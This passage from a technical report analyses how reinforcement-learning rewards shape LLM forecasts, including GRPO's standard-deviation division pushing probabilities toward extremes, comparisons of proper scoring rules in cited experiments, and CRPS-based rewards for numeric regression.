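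GRPO now divides by the standard deviation, which for two rollouts is half the difference between their rewards. The rollout with the higher reward therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the outcome. The 99% forecast gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes that forecast more likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which studies rewards for giving varied answers, also points out that with two rollouts the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

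Using more rollouts preserves some information about the size of the differences, but the bias remains. The table uses the four rollouts from the previous section, with a log reward and an event that happens 70% of the time.

| Stated probability | Average advantage without the division | Divided advantage if the event happens | Divided advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage with the division |
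| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −0.11 | −1.45 | +1.14 | −0.67 |
| 55% | +0.03 | −0.32 | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| 70% | +0.08 | +0.54 | −0.19 | +0.32 |
| 85% | 0.00 | +1.23 | −1.53 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. With it, 85% does.

Bereket and Leskovec derive a formula for this effect. Let q be the true chance and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the rewards for reporting p when the event does and doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the policy's average rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations of the rewards within a group. Then

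true advantage = q · (S(p, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − q) · (S(p, 0) − μ₀)

GRPO's average advantage ≈ q · (S(p, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − q) · (S(p, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

The second formula assumes a large group and leaves out the tiny constant that GRPO adds to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the average estimate for a group of G rollouts is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. With four rollouts, that makes every update 25% smaller but doesn't change which forecasts training reinforces.

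Dividing by σ₁ and σ₀ makes the policy learn as if the odds of the event were q/σ₁ to (1 − q)/σ₀. In the table, σ₁ is 0.28 and σ₀ is 0.52, so training pushes the forecast toward 81% instead of 70%. Ye and colleagues, whose search agent the previous section described, prove that the target forecast equals the true chances only when the rewards have the same spread under every outcome, so they leave out the division.

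The bias also depends on what the policy currently forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec simulated an event with a 70% chance under three policies. When forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the rewards varied equally under both outcomes, and GRPO's advantages were nearly correct. When forecasts were concentrated around 70%, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher forecasts. When nearly all forecasts were close to 100%, it overestimated that advantage even more, so an overconfident policy tends to become more overconfident.

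### The pull towards 0% and 100%

Bereket and Leskovec trained models only with the log score. In an appendix, they show that the Brier reward produces a similar bias in the advantages, and they conjecture that other strictly proper rules would too. The calculation below, which is this report's own, supports the conjecture for any smooth, strictly proper rule when the rollouts' forecasts are close together.

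Suppose the forecasts cluster around m, with a standard deviation of s. In terms of the weight w from the section on honest probabilities, raising the report slightly changes the reward at a rate of

- (1 − m) · w(m) if the event happens
- −m · w(m) if it doesn't

Without the division, the average pull on the report is

q · (1 − m) · w(m) − (1 − q) · m · w(m) = (q − m) · w(m)

This is positive when m is below q and negative when m is above it, so the forecasts settle at the true chance.

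To apply the division, we need the standard deviation of the rewards. It is s · (1 − m) · w(m) if the event happens and s · m · w(m) if it doesn't. Dividing cancels the slopes, leaving a pull of +1/s in the first case and −1/s in the second. On average this is

q/s − (1 − q)/s = (2q − 1)/s

Neither m nor w appears in the result. If the event has a 70% chance, training pushes the forecast up whether it is at 60%, 70% or 95%, until it reaches the highest value allowed. If the chance is 30%, training pushes the forecast down until it reaches the lowest value allowed.

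The linear score from the section on honest probabilities has the same average pull, 2q − 1, so the division in effect turns a strictly proper rule into an improper one that rewards exaggeration. Using the Brier score instead of the log score would not prevent this.

We can also work out the target at each stage. For a tight cluster, σ₁ is proportional to 1 − m and σ₀ to m, so

odds of the target = odds of the true chance × odds of the current forecast

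Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. If a policy's forecasts centre on 50%, training pushes them toward 70%. Once they reach 70%, the target moves to 84%, and once they reach 84%, it moves to 93%, and then to 97%.

The calculation is only approximate when the forecasts are far apart, unless there are just two rollouts. With two, the bolder forecast on the likelier side scores higher with probability q, however far apart the forecasts are. If the chance is exactly 50%, the algorithm doesn't push forecasts in either direction.

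For real questions, q is the frequency of yes among the questions that the model cannot distinguish. If a model has no information about a set of questions, and 30% of them resolve yes, it should answer 30% to all of them. The division would push those answers towards 0%. Because the division makes forecasts more extreme whether or not the model has any evidence, it can't cure hedging.

A short training run, or a penalty for moving far from the original model, can stop the drift before it reaches the end of the scale. Levy's outcome-trained models used GRPO with the division and still settled on 50%, so the bias does not always make forecasts overconfident.

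GRPO's designers developed the division for mathematics problems, where it does much less harm. Each problem has one correct answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If a share t of the responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(t(1 − t)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, in a large group, dividing by it amounts to maximising 2 · arcsin(√t) instead of t. Since this quantity rises with t, the best policy still answers correctly as often as possible.

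In forecasting, the divisor depends on how the event turned out. Dividing by a number fixed before the outcome is known would only rescale the reward, so a proper reward would stay proper.

### A model trained on Polymarket questions

Overconfidence of this kind also appears in forecasts of real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, using a Brier reward and giving the model news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained one version with standard GRPO and an otherwise identical version without the division. They later added 100,000 generated questions and guard-rails that reduced the reward for gibberish, passages in other languages and missing explanations.

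| Training | Forecasts of 0–10% or 90–100% |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 39.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 7.9% |
| With guard-rails and 100,000 more questions | 13.1% |

Many of the GRPO model's forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. One response reads, "Therefore, unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." It contains a verbal hedge, but the reward depended only on the number.

Turtel and colleagues give the same explanation as Bereket and Leskovec but don't derive it. An overconfident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and the division shrinks the rare large losses that would train the model to be less confident.

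The GRPO model's forecasts were more extreme than the outcomes supported. The 39.3% share of extreme forecasts doesn't show this by itself, because some Polymarket questions have nearly certain answers, but a calibrated forecaster with that share would be expected to have a lower Brier loss. A calibrated forecaster's expected loss is the average of p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. Forecasts in the outer tenths of the scale are at least 40 points from 50%, so if 39.3% of forecasts lie there, the average squared distance is at least 0.393 × 0.4², or 0.063, and the expected loss is at most 0.187. The GRPO model's loss on the 3,300 test questions was 0.210, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.200 to 0.220. The evaluation counted unreadable answers as a loss of 0.25, but these could account for the whole excess only if they made up about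 a third of the answers.

The overconfidence raised the Brier loss surprisingly little. The untrained model had a loss of 0.214 and the version without the division 0.206. Even the GRPO model scored slightly better than the untrained model, although the difference is within the margin of error. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, whereas Bereket and Leskovec went through their CRISPR data 16 times, which gave the drift more time to build up.

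### Was 7.9% honest caution or hedging?

The version without the division might have been underconfident, but it might also have been appropriately cautious because it had little information. A calibrated forecaster with its Brier loss of 0.206 would typically be about 21 points from 50%, giving forecasts such as 29% or 71%. Few of those forecasts would need to fall in the outer tenths, so a share of 7.9% doesn't rule out good calibration.

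However, the model was not well calibrated. Its ECE was about 0.097, not much better than the untrained model's 0.118. Shifting the forecasts in each bin to match the observed frequency would have lowered its Brier loss by at least 0.097², or about 0.009. But ECE doesn't show whether the forecasts were too bold or too cautious.

The 13.1% figure is weak evidence that the earlier model was underconfident. Models trained on more questions made more extreme forecasts and were also better calibrated, but they may have learned to extract more from the headlines, which would justify more extreme forecasts. Turtel and colleagues don't report how often events happened at each stated probability, or whether moving the forecasts further from 50% improved the score, either of which would settle the matter. They also don't report the share of market prices below 10% or above 90%, which would help.

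They compare the market and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with models trained on the larger set. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing. Its row shows the average of seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.197 | 0.050 |
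| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Untrained 14B model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The ReMax forecasts are about as well calibrated as the market prices but have a much worse Brier loss. By Murphy's decomposition, most of the difference must come from the market's better resolution. The model had only headlines, while traders could use anything they knew, so its forecasts were probably vaguer more because it lacked information than because it hedged. Similarly, o1 was worse calibrated than GRPO without the division but matched its Brier loss, so o1 probably had better resolution.

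Training repeatedly on the same questions can also make a model overconfident, because a model that has memorized an outcome can answer 0% or 100% and be right. Turtel and colleagues used only one pass because they found that more led to severe overfitting. But repetition doesn't always cause overconfidence. In the CRISPR experiment, the models trained without the division remained calibrated on new genes after many passes.

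### Learning from win rates instead of single outcomes

Even without the division, each outcome is still partly luck. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to forecast a team's chance of winning at different moments of a National Football League (NFL) game. Training it on the games' final results failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in a single result and to updates that corrupted the model's reasoning.

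If a team has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 70% gets a higher Brier reward on average than a forecast of 60%, but the difference is noisy. The 70% forecast scores 0.07 higher if the team wins and 0.13 lower if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.01 per game, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so it would take about 340 games for the average advantage to be twice its standard error.

Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the result of the game with an empirical win rate, the share of past games that teams in a similar state had won. If that share is 70%, a forecast of 70% now always scores better than one of 60%. Levy's market-price targets, described in the previous section, remove the luck in the same way. Both targets should also make GRPO's division harmless, since the divisor no longer depends on a random outcome.

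A win rate estimated from 100 past games has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points if the true chance is 70%. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that such estimates remain noisy when made by grouping similar states. Repeated training on a fixed win rate doesn't average out its error, whereas training on many separate games does average out their luck.

Grouping can also teach a model to hedge. Suppose teams in a given game situation win 70% of the time overall, but 50% when their quarterback is injured and 75% when he is fit. If the reward is based on the overall win rate, it is highest for a forecast of 70% in both cases, so a model that knows about the injury would score worse by using that knowledge. Actual results are noisy, but scoring against them would, on average, favor forecasts of 50% and 75%. Most news events also have no set of nearly identical past cases from which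 to calculate a rate.

The reasoning suffers because the usual update reinforces the argument as well as the forecast, so a bad argument becomes more likely when its forecast scores well by luck. Singh and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. In direct prediction, the model states a probability without reasoning. With a gradient mask, the model still reasons, but only the forecast tokens contribute to the update. They report that with the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from its arguments.

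With direct prediction and the win-rate reward, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. The abstract gives no figures for these calibration comparisons. The frontier model and a simple table-based estimator had the same Brier score as the trained model, which suggests that the trained model had learned little that one couldn't look up. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information about the game.

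Turtel and colleagues trained on single outcomes in both of their studies, and calibration improved, so the NFL experiment does not show that single outcomes are always too noisy to learn from. Noise alone should not make forecasts overconfident, because the average reward is still highest when the forecast matches the true chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that noise may instead favour base-rate forecasts in some training set-ups. The NFL paper's abstract doesn't name the training algorithm. If it was GRPO with the usual division, the bias could have contributed to the poor calibration that the researchers blame on noise.

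## Does the choice of scoring rule change how far a model hedges?

Under every strictly proper rule, the best forecast is the true probability, so a perfectly trained model would give the same forecasts whichever rule supplied its reward. But training runs are finite and models can't fit every question, so they make compromises that depend on how the rule penalises errors. In a 2026 experiment with five rules, none of the trained models settled on the base rate. The log reward probably produced more cautious forecasts than the Brier reward, but the differences were small.

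### Which errors cost more

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, the log loss penalised a report of 90% more than one of 50%, the spherical score penalised the 50% report more, and the Brier score penalised both equally.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that this pattern holds for any yes-or-no event whose chance isn't 50%, when one forecast is too bold and the other too cautious by the same amount. The table shows how much each forecast's expected loss exceeds the honest forecaster's when the true chance is 80%.

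| Rule | Report 60% | Report 65% | Report 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.092 | 0.054 | 0.140 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Spherical | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Under the log score, a report of 60% can do better on average than one of 95%, even when 95% is closer to the true probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before ruling anything out.

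The log loss does not always favour the vaguer forecast. Machete notes that if two forecasts are both too uncertain, it tends to favour the less uncertain one.

### When a model cannot fit every question

If a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, its best forecast under every strictly proper scoring rule is the frequency of yes in the combined group. A lack of information alone therefore doesn't require the model to hedge differently under different rules.

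*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) shows that all suitable losses rank two forecasters the same way only if both report the right probabilities for what they know and one knows everything the other knows.

The rules disagree when a model has the information but can't turn it into the right numbers. Imagine a model that starts at 50% and adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each news article that supports the event. One article warrants a forecast of 70%. Four articles warrant only 80%, because they mostly repeat each other. The model can match either figure but not both. If the two cases are equally common, its best compromise depends on the rule:

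| Rule | Forecast from one article (70% is correct) | Forecast from four articles (80% is correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 60% | 83% |
| Brier | 60% | 84% |
| Spherical | 62% | 88% |
| Beta(8,8) | 70% | 97% |

Beta(8,8), the member of Buja and colleagues' family with α = β = 8, puts nearly all its weight on probabilities around 50%. A model trained on it gets the one-article forecast right but becomes badly overconfident on the four-article one. The log compromise is the most cautious in both cases, hedging on the one-article question to avoid a worse error on the four-article question.

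A large language model isn't limited to such a crude formula, but it uses the same network for every question, so correcting its forecasts on some questions can still disturb its forecasts on others.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules with the same ideal optimum have different "inductive biases or regularization effects" when applied to a limited sample.

### Five rewards, one model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested these differences on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained five copies, one each with the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) scores as the reward. Everything else was the same, including the questions, number of training steps and learning rate.

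Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing, all about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model received summaries of articles published before the forecast date, and the prompt included an instruction to "widen uncertainty" if the summaries were insufficient. The model generated eight rollouts per question. Training used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division that makes forecasts overconfident, and ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32. That is slightly less than one pass through the data if each batch held 32 questions.

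In such a short run, it matters how strongly each reward corrects an error. As the previous section showed, when rollouts cluster around a forecast m and the true chance is q, the average pull on the forecast is (q − m) · w(m). The weights of the five rewards at four points on the scale are:

| Reward | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 11.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
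| Spherical | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | under 0.001 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.002 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.002 |

When a model forecasts 10% for events that have a 5% chance, the correction under Beta(8,8) is about 800 times weaker than under the Brier reward. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight at 12.5% and almost none on high probabilities.

Each model answered every test question five times, and the table shows averages over all the answers. It also shows the results of a forecaster who always predicts 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved yes. Response length is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

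| Forecaster | Brier loss | Log loss | ECE | AUC | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
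| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Models trained with each of the five rewards outperformed the untrained model. The Brier reward lowered the Brier loss by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031), and the Beta(8,8) reward lowered it by 0.013 (interval 0.001 to 0.026).

The Beta(8,8) model had a clearly better Brier loss than the untrained model but almost the same log loss. This suggests that it sometimes gave very low probabilities to events that happened, or very high ones to events that didn't. It also had the worst calibration of the trained models. Both results are consistent with a reward that barely corrects errors in probabilities near 0 or 1.

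The Beta(8,8) model wrote more than seven times as much as the spherical model. The extra reasoning didn't give it a better score, but the five models therefore used different amounts of computation.

### Did the models move towards the base rate?

If the models had learned only the base rate from training, their Brier losses would have been about 0.204. Their actual losses ranged from 0.165 to 0.173, which is 15% to 19% better than the base-rate forecast, while the untrained model was 9% better. By Murphy's decomposition, a loss of 0.165 requires a resolution of at least 0.039, so the frequency of events must have varied across that model's forecast values with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points or more.

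The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one. Whether that counts as hedging depends on where each forecast started and what the evidence supported. A forecast lowered from 50% to 30% looks more definite but is closer to the base rate, while one lowered from 30% to 5% is further from both 50% and the base rate. Turtel and colleagues show histograms of the forecasts but report no measure of sharpness, such as variance.

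Much of the shift was probably a general lowering of the forecasts. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the untrained model seems to have rated events as too likely. But AUC also rose by 0.01 to 0.03. Lowering the forecasts without changing their order would not have affected AUC, so the models also got slightly better at ranking the events by likelihood.

### Bias, information and noise

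Turtel and colleagues tried to separate these effects with the BIN model. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed the model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to explain why some human forecasters do better than others. They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
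| Knows nothing about the tosses | 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows nothing, and thinks heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The second forecaster is biased, the third is informed and the fourth is noisy. The third and fourth give equally varied forecasts, but only the third's vary with the outcome, so the fourth does worse than a forecaster with no information.

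For real events, the BIN model assumes that an event happens if an unseen quantity Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. Z* has a normal distribution with variance 1. The forecaster's reading of the signals is another normal quantity, Z, and the three components are

- bias: μ = average of Z − average of Z*
- information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

The forecaster is unaware of any bias or noise, and so reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Satopää and colleagues compare two forecasters by replacing the first's values of μ, γ and δ with the second's, one at a time, and recording how much the expected Brier loss changes each time. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so they average over all six orders.

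The table gives the estimated contribution of each component under each reward, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier loss. A negative number means the component increased the loss.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

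Lower bias contributed most for every reward, though only barely for Beta(8,8). This supports the view that the models mainly corrected the overall level of their forecasts. Noise was the larger problem for human forecasters in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Satopää and colleagues estimated that removing noise would have cut their Brier score by about half, and removing bias by about a quarter.

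The log and Brier models reached nearly the same Brier loss in different ways. After correcting bias, the Brier model gained mostly from information and the log model mostly from lower noise. If this difference is real, averaging several answers should help the log model less, because Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Taking the median of five answers lowered the log model's Brier loss by 0.003 and the Brier model's by 0.004, a tiny difference in the expected direction.

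The BIN model is poorly suited to detecting hedging. Satopää and colleagues count both overconfidence and underconfidence as noise, but the model's formula for the reported probability gives calibrated forecasts when bias and noise are both zero. Adding noise makes the forecasts overconfident, and the noise parameter δ can't be negative, so no value of δ makes them underconfident. If a forecaster's evidence supports 80% and she habitually reports 60%, she will tend to look poorly informed under the model.

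### Repeating the training

Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, with different random seeds, because chance affects which rollouts a model samples and so what it learns.

| Reward | Brier loss in each run | Mean Brier loss | Mean log loss | Mean ECE | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
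| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | 0.524 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The log reward now has the better average Brier loss, and the Brier reward's lead in AUC has disappeared. Runs with the same reward differ by more than the two averages do, so neither reward is clearly better on Brier loss. The log reward's advantage in calibration is more consistent, although its worst run had an ECE of 0.063, higher than the 0.059 of the Brier reward's best run.

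The contrast in the BIN results remained. Compared with the log models, the Brier models gained 2.5 percentage points from information and lost 2.3 from noise. Turtel and colleagues report a probability above 99.9% for each difference. But the BIN model uses the same μ, γ and δ for all forecasters in a group, so these probabilities don't fully account for variation between training runs.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the contrast is that the Brier models had no more information but made more extreme forecasts. Suppose a calibrated forecaster with γ = 0.30 and no noise, answering questions with a base rate of 50%, moves all her forecasts away from 50%, so that 80% becomes 89%. She has learned nothing, and her ranking of the events is unchanged. Yet the BIN model fits her new forecasts exactly with γ = 0.40 and δ = 0.13, which means more information and more noise.

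The equal AUCs and the Brier models' worse calibration fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the three-seed BIN analysis used the average of five answers per question, and Turtel and colleagues don't report the AUC of those averages. In the original runs, the median of five answers had an AUC of 0.771 for the Brier model and 0.752 for the log model, so the Brier model may have learned something the log model didn't.

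If the explanation is right, the log reward made the forecasts more cautious, as Machete's result would suggest. More cautious forecasts aren't necessarily hedged, and the log models' better calibration suggests that their caution was mostly justified. A direct test would be to move each model's forecasts further from the base rate and check whether the scores improve.

The spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) models had only one training run each. The original Brier losses for log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) lie within 0.0032 of each other, about the same as the spread between runs trained with the same reward. Beta(8,8)'s Brier loss of 0.173 and ECE of 0.095 are worse than those of any of the six repeated runs, but its reward may have needed a different learning rate, and Turtel and colleagues didn't tune the settings separately for each rule.

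The log reward was also milder than the standard log score because Turtel and colleagues kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. The worst log reward for a valid forecast was therefore about −6.9 instead of minus infinity. An unrestricted log score would have penalized extreme errors more heavily and might have produced even more cautious forecasts.

Outside researchers would have trouble checking the results on the same questions, because Turtel and colleagues built the dataset with proprietary software. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the software and trains forecasting models. The other two, Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped create the BIN model. The experiment covers only one language model and one set of questions, most of which resolved no. Beta(2,8) gives little weight to high probabilities, so it might do much worse on questions that mostly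 resolve yes.

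## What happens when numeric forecasts are trained on CRPS or pinball loss?

Rewarding a model for low squared error on each answer pushes it to give the same number every time it is asked the same question. The CRPS removes that pressure, but in a 2026 experiment, models trained on it still gave answers that varied much less than the size of their errors warranted.

### Scoring twelve answers as one forecast

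Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained language models to predict measurable quantities, such as how well a chemical dissolves in water. The model answers each question with one number. Park and colleagues sample K = 12 answers to the same question and treat them as a distribution in which each has probability 1/12. If the answers are p_1 to p_K and the measured value is y, the reward for the whole set is

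R = −(1/K) · Σ |p_k − y| + (1/(2K²)) · Σ Σ |p_k − p_l|

The reward for the full set of twelve answers is minus the CRPS of their distribution. But training needs a separate reward for each rollout, so each rollout's answer gets the reward of the full set minus the reward of the set without that answer. Park and colleagues call this method Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR).

In their example, the measured value is 5 and three rollouts answer 3, 4 and 8. The full set's reward is −0.89.

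| Answer | Minus squared error | Reward of the other two answers | DAR credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The answer 8 is the worst under squared error, but DAR gives it as much credit as 4 because 8 is the only answer above the measured value. The answer 3 gets the least credit because 4 is on the same side and closer to the measured value. GRPO then subtracts the average credit of 0.28, so training makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely.

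### Better predictions, but too little spread

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on five data sets. In two, the model predicted the running time of GPU programs and the peak memory use of Python programs from their source code. In the other three, it predicted properties of molecules from a text description of their structure: solubility in water (ESOL), the energy released when the molecule dissolves (FreeSolv), and lipophilicity, its preference for oil over water. They compared DAR with supervised fine-tuning on the correct numbers and with reinforcement learning that used the negative squared error as the reward. Each model's final prediction was the average of 32 sampled answers.

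DAR gave the best predictions on all five. For running times, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66, against 0.61 for supervised training and 0.60 for the squared-error reward. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward didn't help (0.59). Using the CRPS without the leave-one-out credit gave 0.62.

The squared-error reward left almost no spread in the model's answers, as theory predicts. On the memory task, its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes but were wrong by 29,800 bytes on average. The standard deviation was 303 bytes for the DAR model and 2,070 for the supervised model, though their average errors were also about 29,000 bytes.

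The table shows the results for the molecules. A well-calibrated model's standard deviation would be about as large as its typical error, measured here by root mean squared error. The CRPS figures are scaled within each data set, and lower is better.

| Data set | Training | Typical error | Standard deviation of answers | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESOL | Supervised | 0.881 | 0.171 | 0.307 |
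| ESOL | Squared error | 0.878 | 0.157 | 0.296 |
| ESOL | DAR | 0.871 | 0.255 | 0.279 |
| FreeSolv | Supervised | 2.755 | 0.317 | 0.460 |
| FreeSolv | Squared error | 2.561 | 0.179 | 0.478 |
| FreeSolv | DAR | 2.360 | 0.311 | 0.420 |
| Lipophilicity | Supervised | 0.820 | 0.219 | 0.505 |
| Lipophilicity | Squared error | 0.822 | 0.056 | 0.561 |
| Lipophilicity | DAR | 0.776 | 0.128 | 0.498 |

The DAR models' errors were three to eight times as large as their spread. An average standard deviation can somewhat understate the calibrated spread when the spread varies from molecule to molecule, but probably not by that much. These models were therefore badly overconfident, although less so than the squared-error models. Compared with supervised training, DAR widened the distributions for ESOL but narrowed them for lipophilicity.

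The running-time task shows the same fault in another way. With DAR, the measured value lay within the range of the twelve answers on 53.6% of questions, up from 37.7%. If the measured value were a thirteenth draw from the same distribution, it would lie within that range 11 times out of 13, or about 85% of the time.

Park and colleagues nevertheless report excellent calibration. The average gap between 90% and the actual share of values inside the models' 90% intervals was 0.03 for DAR, 0.15 for supervised training and 0.42 for squared error. But they rescaled every model's spread after training, before measuring these gaps. The result suggests that DAR's spread is larger where its errors are larger, so rescaling can correct it, but doesn't show that the spread was right before rescaling.

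DAR had the best CRPS on four of the five data sets. On the fifth, running times, it scored 0.339, worse than the 0.307 from supervised training. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs on which DAR's narrow distribution did badly, and report that DAR is slightly ahead when the worst 2% of examples are removed. Removing those examples favours overconfident forecasts, because it leaves out the rare heavy losses.

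### Should the spread disappear?

A molecule has only one solubility, so the best forecast under the CRPS is a single point. Park and colleagues note that the CRPS is never below zero and reaches zero only when every answer equals the measured value. They argue that a spread of answers still helps during learning. When answers fall on both sides of the measured value, their errors partly cancel in the average, and the CRPS penalises unnecessary spread more as the answers get closer.

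This argument is correct for a value that the model can learn exactly. A new molecule also has only one solubility, but the model hasn't learned it, so an honest forecast should stay as wide as the range of solubilities among molecules the model can't tell apart.

Repeated training on the same examples could remove the spread anyway. The running-time task had 6,000 training programs, and 300 steps of 256 programs each would take the model through them almost 13 times. If the model memorises their running times, the CRPS correctly rewards it for being certain about them, and that certainty may carry over to new programs. Comparing the spread on training programs with the spread on new ones would test this explanation. Supervised training also left the spread too narrow on the molecules, so the CRPS reward can't be the only cause.

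### The bias from using few samples

The reward formula gives the model slightly too little credit for spread. Its double sum covers K² pairs, but K of these pair an answer with itself and have a distance of zero. Including them multiplies the average distance between answers by 1 − 1/K.

In the earlier example of a standard normal outcome, the honest forecast was best only when the credit for spread, c, was ½. Here c = ½ · (1 − 1/K), which is less than ½, so the best normal forecast is too narrow.

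If the forecast can have any shape, the optimum is even simpler. Let G(x) be the true probability that the outcome is at most x, F(x) the forecast probability, and a = 1 − 1/K. At each threshold x, the expected loss is

F + G − 2FG − a · F · (1 − F)

Setting its derivative with respect to F to zero gives F = ½ + (G − ½)/a, limited to the range 0 to 1. This is the true distribution with a probability of 1/(2K) removed from each tail and the rest scaled up so that the total is 1. A model trained perfectly on this reward would never output values in those tails.

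| Answers per question | Best normal standard deviation (truth is 1) | Probability removed from each tail | Outcomes inside the best forecast's 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.63 | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 6.3% | 78.8% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 4.2% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 0.92 | 2.1% | 86.3% |

Dividing the double sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² corrects this by averaging the distance only over pairs of different answers. Statisticians often call this version the fair CRPS. For any K of at least two, its expected value equals the exact CRPS of the policy's distribution, so the true distribution is again the best forecast. Leave-one-out credit needs at least three answers, because two must remain after one is removed.

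Park and colleagues use the uncorrected formula. They acknowledge in an appendix that it rewards spread too little and that the bias vanishes as K grows. GRPO makes the bias slightly worse because the full set's reward appears in every answer's credit and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, leaving only the rewards of eleven-answer sets. This lowers the best standard deviation for a normal forecast from 0.85 to 0.84. A spread about 15% too narrow matters for calibration, but the bias is far too small to explain a spread three to eight times narrower than the errors.

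Park and colleagues also varied K. On the running-time task, the rank correlation was 0.59 with 4 answers, 0.65 with 8, and 0.66 with 12 or 24. These figures measure how well the averaged predictions rank the programs, so they don't show whether a larger K also widened the distributions.

### GRPO's division also favours narrow forecasts

GRPO divides the credits by their standard deviation within each group. Park and colleagues consider this a benefit because it removes the units and lets them use the same settings for milliseconds and bytes. But the divisor depends on the outcome, as it does with yes-or-no forecasts.

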